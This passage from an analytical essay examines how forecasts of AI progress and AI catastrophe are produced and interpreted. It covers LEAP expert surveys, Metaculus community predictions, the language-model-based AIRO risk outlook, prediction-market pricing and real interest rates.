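The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which titotal reports that the institute used, the expert in the first example should say 36%, the average of the possible vote shares. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and result, they should say 20%, the share they expect in the more likely case. Few panelists probably worked this out during the survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it a description of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to answering with an ordinary probability. Some of the answers behind the 23% are therefore probabilities and others are vote shares, and nobody knows how many there are of each.

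Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, first noticed the problem, and titotal raised it with the institute. The team accepted the criticism and changed the wording. The report now says that the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The team also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute post that launched the panel, as comments under the post confirm. At least one repost of the full report still has the original sentence.

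Bouchard also objected that calling a scenario the "best match" is a weaker claim than saying it will happen, since panelists have to pick one of three scenarios even if none fits. Bouchard's other objection was that the slow scenario still assumes fairly fast progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Panelists who expect much less than that still have to assign their probability to the slow scenario, so the 28% average for slow progress may reflect the views of many who expect something even slower.

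The institute defended the form of the question but not the way it had reported the answer. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, argued that it is useful to know what experts think their peers will conclude, because a stubborn panelist's own verdict in 2030 may not depend on the facts. Karger also said that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, since the claim that experts expect slower progress than company leaders doesn't depend on this one answer. But a reader who wanted a single number for the chance of transformative AI by 2030 would have picked this one, and even the corrected number doesn't measure that chance.

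In Wave 8 the institute used a better version of the idea. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. This question has a yes-or-no outcome, so the answer is a true probability, though of agreement about AGI and not of AGI itself. The median was 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does, and the median was 2050. The institute's heading calls this a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the assumption. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until around 2057.

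Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, has also complained about a short summary of LEAP. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it objected that the institute's post on Wave 5 left out nuance that was in the full report. The company had an obvious interest in the topic, which was when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting.

For the scenario question, titotal proposes asking panelists directly how likely each speed of progress is, and adding a separate question, which the institute can score, about the panel's verdict. The direct answers would earn no prize for accuracy, but they would supply the weights missing from the Wave 9 forecasts.

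## Metaculus and automated forecasts

LEAP's organisers send out a survey about once a month and may wait most of a year before repeating a question. Two other sources provide new forecasts more often, and neither involves betting money. The forecasting website Metaculus updates its figures as users enter forecasts, and the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), launched in September 2026, collects new forecasts from language models every week.

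### How Metaculus produces a number

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast. Users and staff propose questions, and moderators edit them to make the resolution rules clear. On a yes-or-no question people enter a probability, and on a question about a date they spread their probability over a range of years. They can revise a forecast until the question closes. Administrators then settle the question, or annul it if the rules don't fit what happened. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate at about 8%.

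Scores depend on the probability *p* that a person gave to what actually happened. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a Baseline score that is 0 for an answer of 50% and 100 for complete certainty in the right answer:

*score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)*

Metaculus's scoring rule, like LEAP's, gives people the best expected score when they state what they believe. Metaculus averages the score over the time the question is open, so a forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands. A separate Peer score compares each person with everyone else on the same question.

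To combine the forecasts, Metaculus keeps only the latest one from each person, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to

*exp(√n)*

Metaculus combines forecasts into a Community Prediction, which gives newer forecasts more weight but doesn't account for forecasters' expertise or track record. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 59 forecasts have half the total weight and the newest 200 have about 91%. Metaculus used to calculate another figure that weighted forecasters by past performance, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, that figure was barely more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.107 against 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

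Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says that the site is not a prediction market. In a market, someone who is sure the price is wrong can move it further by buying more. On Metaculus, each person has one forecast, however much they know, and correcting the crowd earns points, medals or sometimes a tournament prize. The crowd has still done well on short-range questions. In the annual contest linked to Scott Alexander's blog, its combined forecast, the Community Prediction, beat 99.5% of entrants in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024.

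Forecasters can also score well by copying the Community Prediction. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports the opinion of one author, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, that a newcomer who always entered the community median could reach the top 100 within months. Forecasters who copy the median rarely update their predictions, which makes it slower to react to news. Metaculus has since changed its scores and now hides the Community Prediction when a question opens, but hiding it then doesn't prevent copying on a question that has been open for years.

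### The arrival date of general AI

One of Metaculus's most cited questions is when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. To count, a single system has to pass several tests. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on Manifold, one test is a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose the system as a machine, and another is assembling a model car from written instructions.

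The Community Prediction for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was still around 2040 in late 2022, but by February 2025 it was April 2030. The date then moved later. A related question by Anthony (2020) showed June 2033 at the end of October 2025, and a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032. By late 2026, Metaculus showed April 2030 again.

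| Reading | Median date | Middle half of the probability | Forecasters | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 | 5.1 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | about 1,800 | 7.6 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | not shown in the copy | about 1,800 | 6.5 |
| Late 2026 | 15 April 2030 | not shown on the page | about 1,900 | 3.4 |

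The first and last dates are only 11 days apart, but the crowd's view has in effect shifted three or four years towards earlier arrival. In February 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by October 2026, and it didn't. Someone who held that view and learned only that it hadn't arrived by then would have to spread their remaining 75% over later years. Their new median would be the date by which the old curve reached 62.5%, which is in 2033 or 2034, three or four years after the crowd's latest date.

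The same effect appears in a companion question with easier tests, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In December 2024, the Metaculus forecast was 11 December 2026. By July 2025, it had moved nearly five months later, to 2 May 2027. Seven months had passed, so the expected wait was about two months shorter.

### What moves the date

News is the obvious cause of updates to the forecast. Users list "key factors" under the question, and in late 2026 these included a collapse in funding for AI companies, a war over Taiwan and export controls on chips. Another was a post of 10 November 2026 in which AI Futures wrote that an intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 after all. Metaculus users who update because of that post are relying on other forecasters' change of mind, so their updates are not independent evidence.

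The date can also move because different people are forecasting. About 400 people joined the question between February 2025 and late 2026. If theirs were the 400 newest forecasts, they would have more than 99% of the weight, and the curve would compare two separate groups of people. Earlier users also return and update, so the newcomers' real share is lower, but the published curve doesn't show what it is. If 1,840 people expected general AI around 2033, and 60 newcomers who expected it around 2029 arrived in one week, the displayed date would move about two years earlier, or more, without anyone changing their mind.

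To remove stale forecasts, Metaculus by default withdraws each one after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster confirms it. But this question is due to close in December 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years. The weighting gives a forecast from 2020 almost no influence, but the forecaster still counts towards the 1,900.

Finally, forecasters may change how they read the rules. Suppose someone expects a capable system in 2028 but thinks nobody will organise the two-hour test until 2030. If they decide that administrators will accept weaker evidence, their forecast moves to 2028, even though their view of the technology hasn't changed. Some people also doubt that passing the tests would show general intelligence. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, a play-money market, a handful of traders put a 76% chance on the system that meets the question's criteria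 falling short of what the market's creator would call AGI.

Metaculus could separate these causes with data it already has by publishing a second curve for only the people who forecast both before and after a given date. LEAP makes the same comparison of matched respondents. If forecasters also explained each update, it would help readers tell whether they were responding to news or to a new reading of the rules.

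### Whose opinion the curve shows

It's unclear how many of the 1,900 forecasters are AI experts, because Metaculus doesn't require credentials and the question page shows the number of forecasters but not their occupations. Some probably work in AI, but a leading researcher has no more influence than a student who joined on the same day.

The crowd isn't representative of the public either. Metaculus describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes and lists effective altruism among its main subjects. Aguirre, one of its two founders, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI. People who expect general AI soon are presumably more likely to seek out a question about it and keep their forecasts up to date.

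The curve is best read as the view of hobbyist forecasters who recently visited this question. It may be a good forecast, but it is weak evidence of what experts believe. LEAP's median date for when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists was 2050, two decades later, though different definitions explain some of the gap.

The scores also give people little reason to keep a forecast on this question current. If a question resolves early, Metaculus scores the remaining time until the scheduled close as zero, because otherwise people could gain by overstating the chance of early events. If general AI arrives in April 2030, someone who forecasts perfectly from now until then will have covered 3.4 of the question's 179 years and will score about 3.5 points, rather than the maximum of 183.

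### A "yes" that nobody would live to see scored

Scoring works worse still for extinction. Suppose someone believes the risk is *q* and enters *p*. Normally their expected score is

*q × score(p) + (1 − q) × score(1 − p)*

and it is highest when *p* equals *q*. If humanity dies out, nobody collects the first term. What remains only grows as *p* falls, so the best answer is the lowest one that the site accepts, 0.1%.

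If humanity survives, someone who believes the chance of extinction is 10% and enters that figure will score 85, compared with 99.9 for entering 0.1%. An honest answer therefore loses that person about 15 points, but someone who believes 1% loses little more than one, so the most worried people have the strongest incentive to understate the risk. That incentive is probably weak in practice, because a question about 2100 won't be scored for decades and most of today's users will be dead by then. For the same reason, people who exaggerate the risk to raise the alarm have almost nothing to lose, so the scoring rules don't determine whether answers end up too low or too high.

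Metaculus has also asked two separate questions: whether a catastrophe at the 10% threshold will happen before 2100 and, if so, whether AI will have been the main cause. Survivors could score both. If the threshold were extinction instead, the second question could never be scored, because administrators would annul it if extinction didn't happen and nobody would be left to resolve it if extinction did.

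Metaculus also can't record very low forecasts, because users can't enter a probability below 0.1%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, a thousand times lower.

Less extreme disasters are harder to define. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, and a reader asked whether the loss of about $1 trillion in technology shares when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous would count. Most of the questions ruled it out, but two did not, including one about an AI-related disaster that kills a million people or does $1 trillion of damage before 2070. A forecaster could give that question a high probability while expecting nothing worse than a similar fall in share prices.

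### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

AIRO uses four language models instead of a crowd of forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the institute selects the eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, with no more than one from each family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

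The first published forecasts date from 10 September 2026. They use the 10% threshold, as LEAP does:

| Catastrophe | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

AIRO's 6% for 2050 is three times the 2% that LEAP's experts gave in answer to a similar question. If we spread the AI figures evenly over each period, the annual risk is 0.01% in the first year, about 0.14% from then until the end of 2030, 0.29% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.14% afterwards. The annual risk in the models' forecasts is apparently highest in the 2030s and 2040s.

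The four models disagree about how dangerous AI is. Opus 5 gave 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other two models must both have answered between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was well below all the others.

The dashboard also covers smaller events. Either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage meets the threshold for one severity level, so a forecast for that level isn't the probability of 100,000 deaths. The launch post repeats the common misreading of Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction.

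The institute also asks how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the best score on the capabilities index six months ahead (the median for March 2027 was 176), then repeats its risk forecast assuming that the score reaches the 75th percentile of its first forecast. That assumption multiplied the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by 1.42, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The question is useful because the condition will be settled within months. If the score is that high, readers can check whether the models' risk forecasts rise as much as predicted. As with LEAP's scenarios, the multiplier doesn't show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by a corresponding amount.

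### How well language models forecast

The case for AIRO depends on the models' forecasting record, which improved quickly in 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. This is more elaborate than asking one model, so its success doesn't carry over directly to the four models in AIRO.

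The institute also has to estimate how superforecasters would have done since 2024, when it last collected their answers. On some questions, forecasters can see a market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had been shown. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters did without the correction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions can be answered from sports or climate records, and notes that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasting, but copying is a real concern.

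Metaculus runs a separate contest between AI forecasting bots and ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of a team of the ten best bots relative to the Pros, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots relative to Pros, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
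| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to establish which side was better (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the result applies only to the best bots. Bots also did well in an open competition on the same site, where AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that models couldn't compete with the best humans.

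More capable models also tend to forecast better. Bosse and colleagues tested several models on questions that resolved between October and December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had an average squared error of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179.

### From next month to 2050

All this evidence comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* gives the typical example of a September 2025 question about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. Forecasters can answer that well by looking up how often such records are broken, but they have no similar data on how often civilisations survive the arrival of superhuman AI.

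Very small probabilities are also hard to check even when the events are ordinary. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.5% to each of a series of independent events, another gives 0.05%, and the first forecaster is right. On average, it would take about 430 events for the results to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. AIRO's forecast for 2030 concerns a single event, so its outcome can't show which of those two figures was better.

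Like the models in Kauk's study, AIRO's models may be repeating published estimates, since their web searches can return expert surveys, LEAP's reports and Metaculus. A new survey could therefore shift AIRO's figure even if the danger has not changed.

### When a new model looks like a new opinion

The institute always uses the highest-scoring models, so the composition of its four-model panel changes as better ones appear. Suppose the two middle models both gave 6% for 2050, and the institute replaces GPT-6 Astra, which gave 7.5%, with a newer model that gives 2%. The four forecasts are now 1.5%, 2%, 6% and 6%, and the median falls from 6% to 4%. The chart would show the risk dropping by a third, though the three remaining models had not changed their forecasts and nothing in the world had changed the risk.

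Kauk provides some evidence about how such changes might affect the estimates, although its question, unlike AIRO's, had no deadline and its models did no research. More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one costing $16. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones. Regular upgrades therefore needn't raise AIRO's figure, but a switch to much more expensive models might.

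Statisticians face the same problem when products in a price index are discontinued, and their usual solution would work here. The institute could run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks and measure changes in the forecast using only the models present in both periods. It already publishes each model's forecast separately, so readers can follow one model for as long as it is included.

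A model with fixed weights is in one respect a better panel member than a person. It keeps no memory of last week's answer and isn't changed by taking part, so a lasting change in its forecast must come from the information it is given or from how the institute asks the question. Random variation between runs can hide a small change, but it is easy to run the model several times and average the results. In Kauk's study, averaging five runs raised the share of variation that reflected stable differences from 0.54 to 0.85.

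## Prediction markets and bond prices

Metaculus rewards accurate forecasters with points, while AIRO's models have nothing at stake. In a prediction market, people bet real or play money on their forecasts, and anyone who thinks a price is wrong can try to profit by correcting it. Investors do something similar on a far larger scale when they buy government bonds, because the interest they demand depends partly on what they expect to happen.

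### How a price becomes a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a "yes" costs 6 cents and you think the event is 10% likely, the contract is worth 10 cents to you on average, so you expect to gain 4 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 2% would rather buy a "no" for 94 cents. The price moves until the two sides balance, and observers read a price of 6 cents as a 6% probability.

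Where they balance depends on how much money each trader has. In a standard model, traders bet so as to make their wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. At a price *p*, a trader with wealth *w* and belief *q* then buys a number of contracts proportional to *w*(*q* − *p*), and a negative number means buying "no". The two sides cancel out only if

*p = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)*

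The price is therefore an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. Ten AI researchers with $100 each who all say 20%, and one trader with $9,000 who says 2%, would produce a price of 3.8%. If the researchers doubled their stakes, the price would rise to 5.3% because of another composition change, this time in dollars rather than people.

AI systems may soon be among the richest traders. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a founder whose AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the exchange Kalshi. As such systems win money from people, prices will increasingly reflect language models' forecasts.

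Traders also have reasons to buy other than their beliefs about what will happen. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that intelligence analysts state how confident they are in their evidence, but a price can't show this because nobody knows why a given trader is buying. One possible motive is insurance. If a dollar is worth one and a half times as much to investors during a crash in AI shares as at other times, they will pay about 5.9 cents for a contract that pays $1 in a crash, even if they consider a crash only 4% likely.

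Real money may matter less than one would expect. Servan-Schreiber, who has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years, argues in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) that play money also works, and cites an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small groups of elite forecasters beat larger, less select crowds, while markets and polls of forecasters did about equally well. This suggests that the choice of forecasters matters more than whether they bet.

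### What people were trading in late 2026

According to Alexander, prediction markets had grown from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry by mid-2026. Much of the trading is on sport, which accounts for 43.2 million trades in the Kalshi data that *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analyses. Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that markets "only have a small sample of general-interest questions".

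A contract about Anthropic shows what real-money trading on AI can look like. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had these quotes:

| Valuation at listing | Displayed chance | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | 1.5% | 2.4¢ | 99.4¢ | $12,323 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 6.5% | 7.8¢ | 94.9¢ | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 65.5% | 68.3¢ | 37.3¢ | $67,976 |
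| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% | 21¢ | 85¢ | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% | 11.1¢ | 96.8¢ | $52,326 |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | under 1% | 0.6¢ | 99.7¢ | $17,232 |
| Over $2.50 trillion | under 1% | 0.3¢ | 99.8¢ | $12,378 |

A "yes" and a "no" together always pay $1, but for a valuation of $2.00–2.25 trillion they cost $1.08. Someone who put the chance between 3.2% and 11.1% would have expected to lose money by buying either. The displayed 7% is the middle of that range. Gaps like this matter most for unlikely events, because they are large relative to the probability. Here the top of the range is more than three times the bottom.

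The whole contract had a volume of $319,365. *Mantic Monday* mentions $6 million invested in a question about whether Iran's leader would lose power, about 19 times as much. Volume counts past trades, so it doesn't show depth, which is how many contracts someone could buy now before the price moves. A contract can have a large volume from one busy week and almost no depth afterwards.

A second contract, on whether the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year, stood at 6% on 10 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) took this to mean a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December". That follows only if the contract's rules count every serious fall in AI shares as a burst bubble. If they require, say, a 50% fall in an index, investors could lose 40% of their money and the contract would still settle as "no".

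The platforms also settle contracts in different ways. According to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), Kalshi has a committee that reviews outcomes, while Polymarket uses an "optimistic oracle", in which a proposed answer stands unless someone challenges it within two hours. Two contracts with the same title can therefore pay out differently, so a gap between their prices doesn't necessarily mean that traders disagree about what will happen.

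Anthropic's valuation and falls in share prices are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Manifold's users trade play money on questions closer to p(doom), including general AI and whether AI will wipe out humanity. Some of these markets are tiny, such as one in which a handful of traders judged whether Metaculus's criteria for general AI are too weak. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* finds a better balance between what traders want to bet on and what readers want to know in markets that monitor near-term risks, such as a bank failure by the end of the month. Those events are easy to verify, and traders are paid soon.

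### Thin markets

Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers. On a question that few people follow, there may be nobody to trade with, so some markets use an automatic market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. *The Meta-Episteme* gives the formula for the best-known kind, the logarithmic market maker. If it has sold *y* "yes" contracts and *n* "no" contracts, it should have collected

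*C = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))*

with each new buyer paying the increase in *C*. The price of "yes" is *e^(y/b)* divided by the sum in the brackets. The parameter *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price. Buying "yes" leaves *n* unchanged, and a little algebra then gives the cost of raising the price from *p* to *p′*:

*cost = b · ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′))*

With *b* = $1,000, moving the price from 5% to 10% costs 1,000 × ln(0.95/0.90), or about $54. One person could spend that much to give a newspaper the headline that the market's estimate of an AI disaster had doubled. The $54 buys 747 contracts, which are worth about $37 on average if the true chance is still 5%, so the expected cost is about $17.

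Correcting the price is much more expensive. To bring it back to 5%, a new trader has to buy 747 "no" contracts at more than 90 cents each, which takes $693. The trader's expected profit is $17, equal to the first buyer's expected loss. That is a return of 2.4%, which is attractive if the contract settles next week but poor if it settles in four years.

A larger *b* would help. With *b* = $1 million, the same move would cost $54,000, but the operator could lose up to *b* · ln 2, or $693,000, on a contract that opened at 50%. Companies and governments might be willing to pay that much for the information, but a hobbyist who opens a market on human extinction probably isn't.

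### Money tied up for years

Even in a deep market, a trader who sells an overpriced contract has to leave money with the platform until it settles. Selling a "yes" at price *p* amounts to buying a "no" for 1 − *p*, which pays $1 at the end if the event hasn't happened. A deposit at an interest rate *r* turns 1 − *p* into (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^*T* after *T* years. So a seller who is certain that the event won't happen gains more than a depositor only if

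*p > 1 − 1 / (1 + r)^T*

With 5% interest and four years to run, the threshold is 17.7%. A price of 15% could persist even if every trader thought the event impossible, because none would gain by selling.

Few people are certain, and doubt widens the range. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would sell only above 21.8% and buy only below 4.1%, because buyers also give up the interest they could earn on a deposit. At any price in between, the deposit is better. Reading such a price as a p(doom) could therefore give an estimate several times too high, even if no trader made a mistake.

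The effect grows quickly with the length of the contract. For a contract that runs to the end of 2100, the threshold is above 97%. For the AI bubble contract, which had 82 days left on 10 October, it was only about 1%, so lost interest can't explain the 6% price. In the Anthropic contract, some traders were willing to tie up 99.7 cents to gain 0.3 cents on a valuation above $2.50 trillion. A deposit at 5% earns that much in about three weeks, which suggests they expected to get their money back long before the contract's December 2027 deadline.

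*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found, as one would expect from this, that long shots were overpriced, favourites were underpriced, and both errors were larger when settlement was further away. Other causes, such as gamblers' fondness for long shots, could produce the same pattern.

Platforms can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi started doing this in 2024, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward for holding certain long-running contracts. If a trader earns 4% on the platform and could earn 5% elsewhere, the four-year threshold falls from 17.7% to 3.8%. A price of 15% is then informative again, but probabilities of 1% or 2% are still too low to measure this way.

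Long-running contracts also attract little money for a broader reason. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) argues that prediction markets lack features that make other markets attractive. Shareholders can all gain if companies grow, but in a prediction market one trader's gain is another's loss, so people saving for retirement have no reason to take part.

### A bet that pays nobody

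Extinction contracts have a worse problem, because their value to a buyer is the same whether the buyer puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 90%. A winning "yes" is worth nothing, since its owner can't spend the money. A "no" pays $1 in every future in which anyone can spend it, so it is in effect a bond, and at 5% interest a bond that pays $1 at the end of 2100 is worth 2.7 cents today. The platform still has to charge $1 for the pair, so neither side is a sensible purchase.

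People may still trade such a contract to express a view, or because they hope to resell it later to someone more frightened. If they buy to resell, the price reflects their guesses about other people's moods. A jump in price after a resignation like Jacob Coxon's could then be a good forecast of how many alarmed buyers would follow.

Manifold's play money doesn't solve this problem, for the same reason Metaculus's points don't. Prices on Manifold are more like the results of an opinion poll that gives extra weight to active traders.

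One proposed fix is to pay the worried person in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Suppose either could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, which turns $100 into $129 over 13 years. Yudkowsky's side of the bet is then worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of having to repay is below 129/200, or about 65%, and so puts the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 above about 35%. Caplan's side is worth taking for anyone who puts that chance lower.

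A market in such loans would have to deal with default. A lender may charge a high rate because they fear extinction or because they distrust the borrower, and no one can tell which from the rate alone. Lenders usually guard against default by requiring collateral. But worried people want the loan only so that they can spend the money while the world still exists, and having to lock up an equal sum would cancel that benefit.

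Another fix is to bet on events short of extinction. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes contracts one, two and five years ahead on official US statistics, including labour-force participation and wages in particular occupations. Traders could also bet on disasters that kill a thousand people. Such markets would be useful in themselves, but deriving p(doom) from them also requires knowing how likely extinction is with and without such a disaster, which these markets don't measure.

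Traders could also bet on future surveys, for example on whether the mean p(doom) in the next round of LEAP will be higher than in the last. Such a contract would be useful for tracking expert opinion because it is directly about that opinion and would settle within months. LEAP's organisers already do something similar by asking panelists to forecast whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

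But the price would reflect every fault of the survey. If the organisers planned to invite more safety researchers, informed traders would correctly push the price up. Respondents could also bet on the result and choose their answers to win. In a panel of 200, one person who says 60% instead of 10% raises the mean by only 0.25 percentage points, but ten such people raise it by 2.5 points, more than the margin of error on LEAP's matched comparisons. Using the median would make such manipulation harder, though a median that has stayed at 5% for years gives people little to bet on.

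### A million forecasts

The doubts so far apply to contracts with little money in them, distant dates or outcomes that would prevent payment. Ordinary contracts have a good record. In October 2026, a Tel Aviv University team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered ten years and 12 subject areas, with times to settlement ranging from hours to years.

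The team mainly tested calibration. A set of forecasts is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, since one dry day doesn't refute a forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the team's abstract, which describes the forecasts as "overall highly calibrated". Tabarrok, an economist who has long supported these markets, was not surprised by the result.

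The forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). They became more accurate later, mostly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without this skill, for example by giving every event in a group a 30% chance when 30% of them happen. *The knowability of the future*, an earlier version of the study, goes further and concludes from the early calibration that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed".

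The exceptions matter more for AI. Participants overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those of events involving elections. Most questions about AI progress would count as technology, and questions about an AI arms race or treaty would probably count as international relations. Such events priced at 10% can be expected to happen somewhat less than 10% of the time.

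A question like "Will this happen by 2030?" can settle early only as "yes", because a "no" has to wait for the deadline. Unless researchers allow for this, a collection of settled questions contains too many early "yes" results, which makes past forecasts look too low. Participants' technology forecasts were still too high, which is a reason to take that bias seriously.

As with the language models' record, though, prediction markets' success on ordinary questions can't show that a low p(doom) is accurate. Traders who correctly bet on extinction also wouldn't be alive to be paid.

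Single contracts are hard to judge even when they do pay out. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes a Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026. The contract stood at 19% after an outbreak on a cruise ship in May and later fell to 5%. Traders may have panicked at first, or 19% may have been reasonable until further cases failed to appear. A contract on AI disasters that jumped after an alarming incident and sank a month later would be hard to judge for the same reason.

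### What interest rates should show

Government bonds avoid some of these problems. The market is far too large for anyone to move prices with $54, and bondholders earn interest while they wait. In a 2024 working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that bond prices should show whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse.

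The argument starts from a choice between spending and saving. Someone who gives up a little consumption now gets 1 + *r* times as much next year, where *r* is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. They value next year's consumption less for three reasons. They are impatient (at a rate *ρ*), they may not be alive to enjoy it (a yearly extinction hazard *δ*), and if consumption grows at a rate *g*, they will be richer and need the extra less. Economists usually assume that the value of a little extra consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^(−*γ*), so a higher *γ* means that it falls faster as people get richer. Saving a little more is worth exactly what it costs when

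*c₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) · e^(−(ρ + δ)) · c₁^(−γ)*

Taking logarithms gives, for small rates,

*r ≈ ρ + δ + γg*

If people expect to die soon, they want to spend now. If they expect to be fabulously rich soon, they want to spend now as well, or even to borrow. In both cases lenders become scarce and the interest rate has to rise. Here is what the formula gives when impatience is 1% and *γ* is 1:

| What people expect | Hazard *δ* | Growth *g* | Real interest rate |
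|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no extinction risk | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Growth of 30% a year | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| 50% chance of extinction within 20 years | 3.5% | 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% chance of extinction within 10 years | 1.1% | 2% | 4.1% |
| 5% chance of extinction within 30 years | 0.2% | 2% | 3.2% |

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the argument, long-term real rates in rich countries were around 2% or lower, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI in the coming decades. They also showed that rates have tended to be higher when and where people expected faster growth, as the formula implies.

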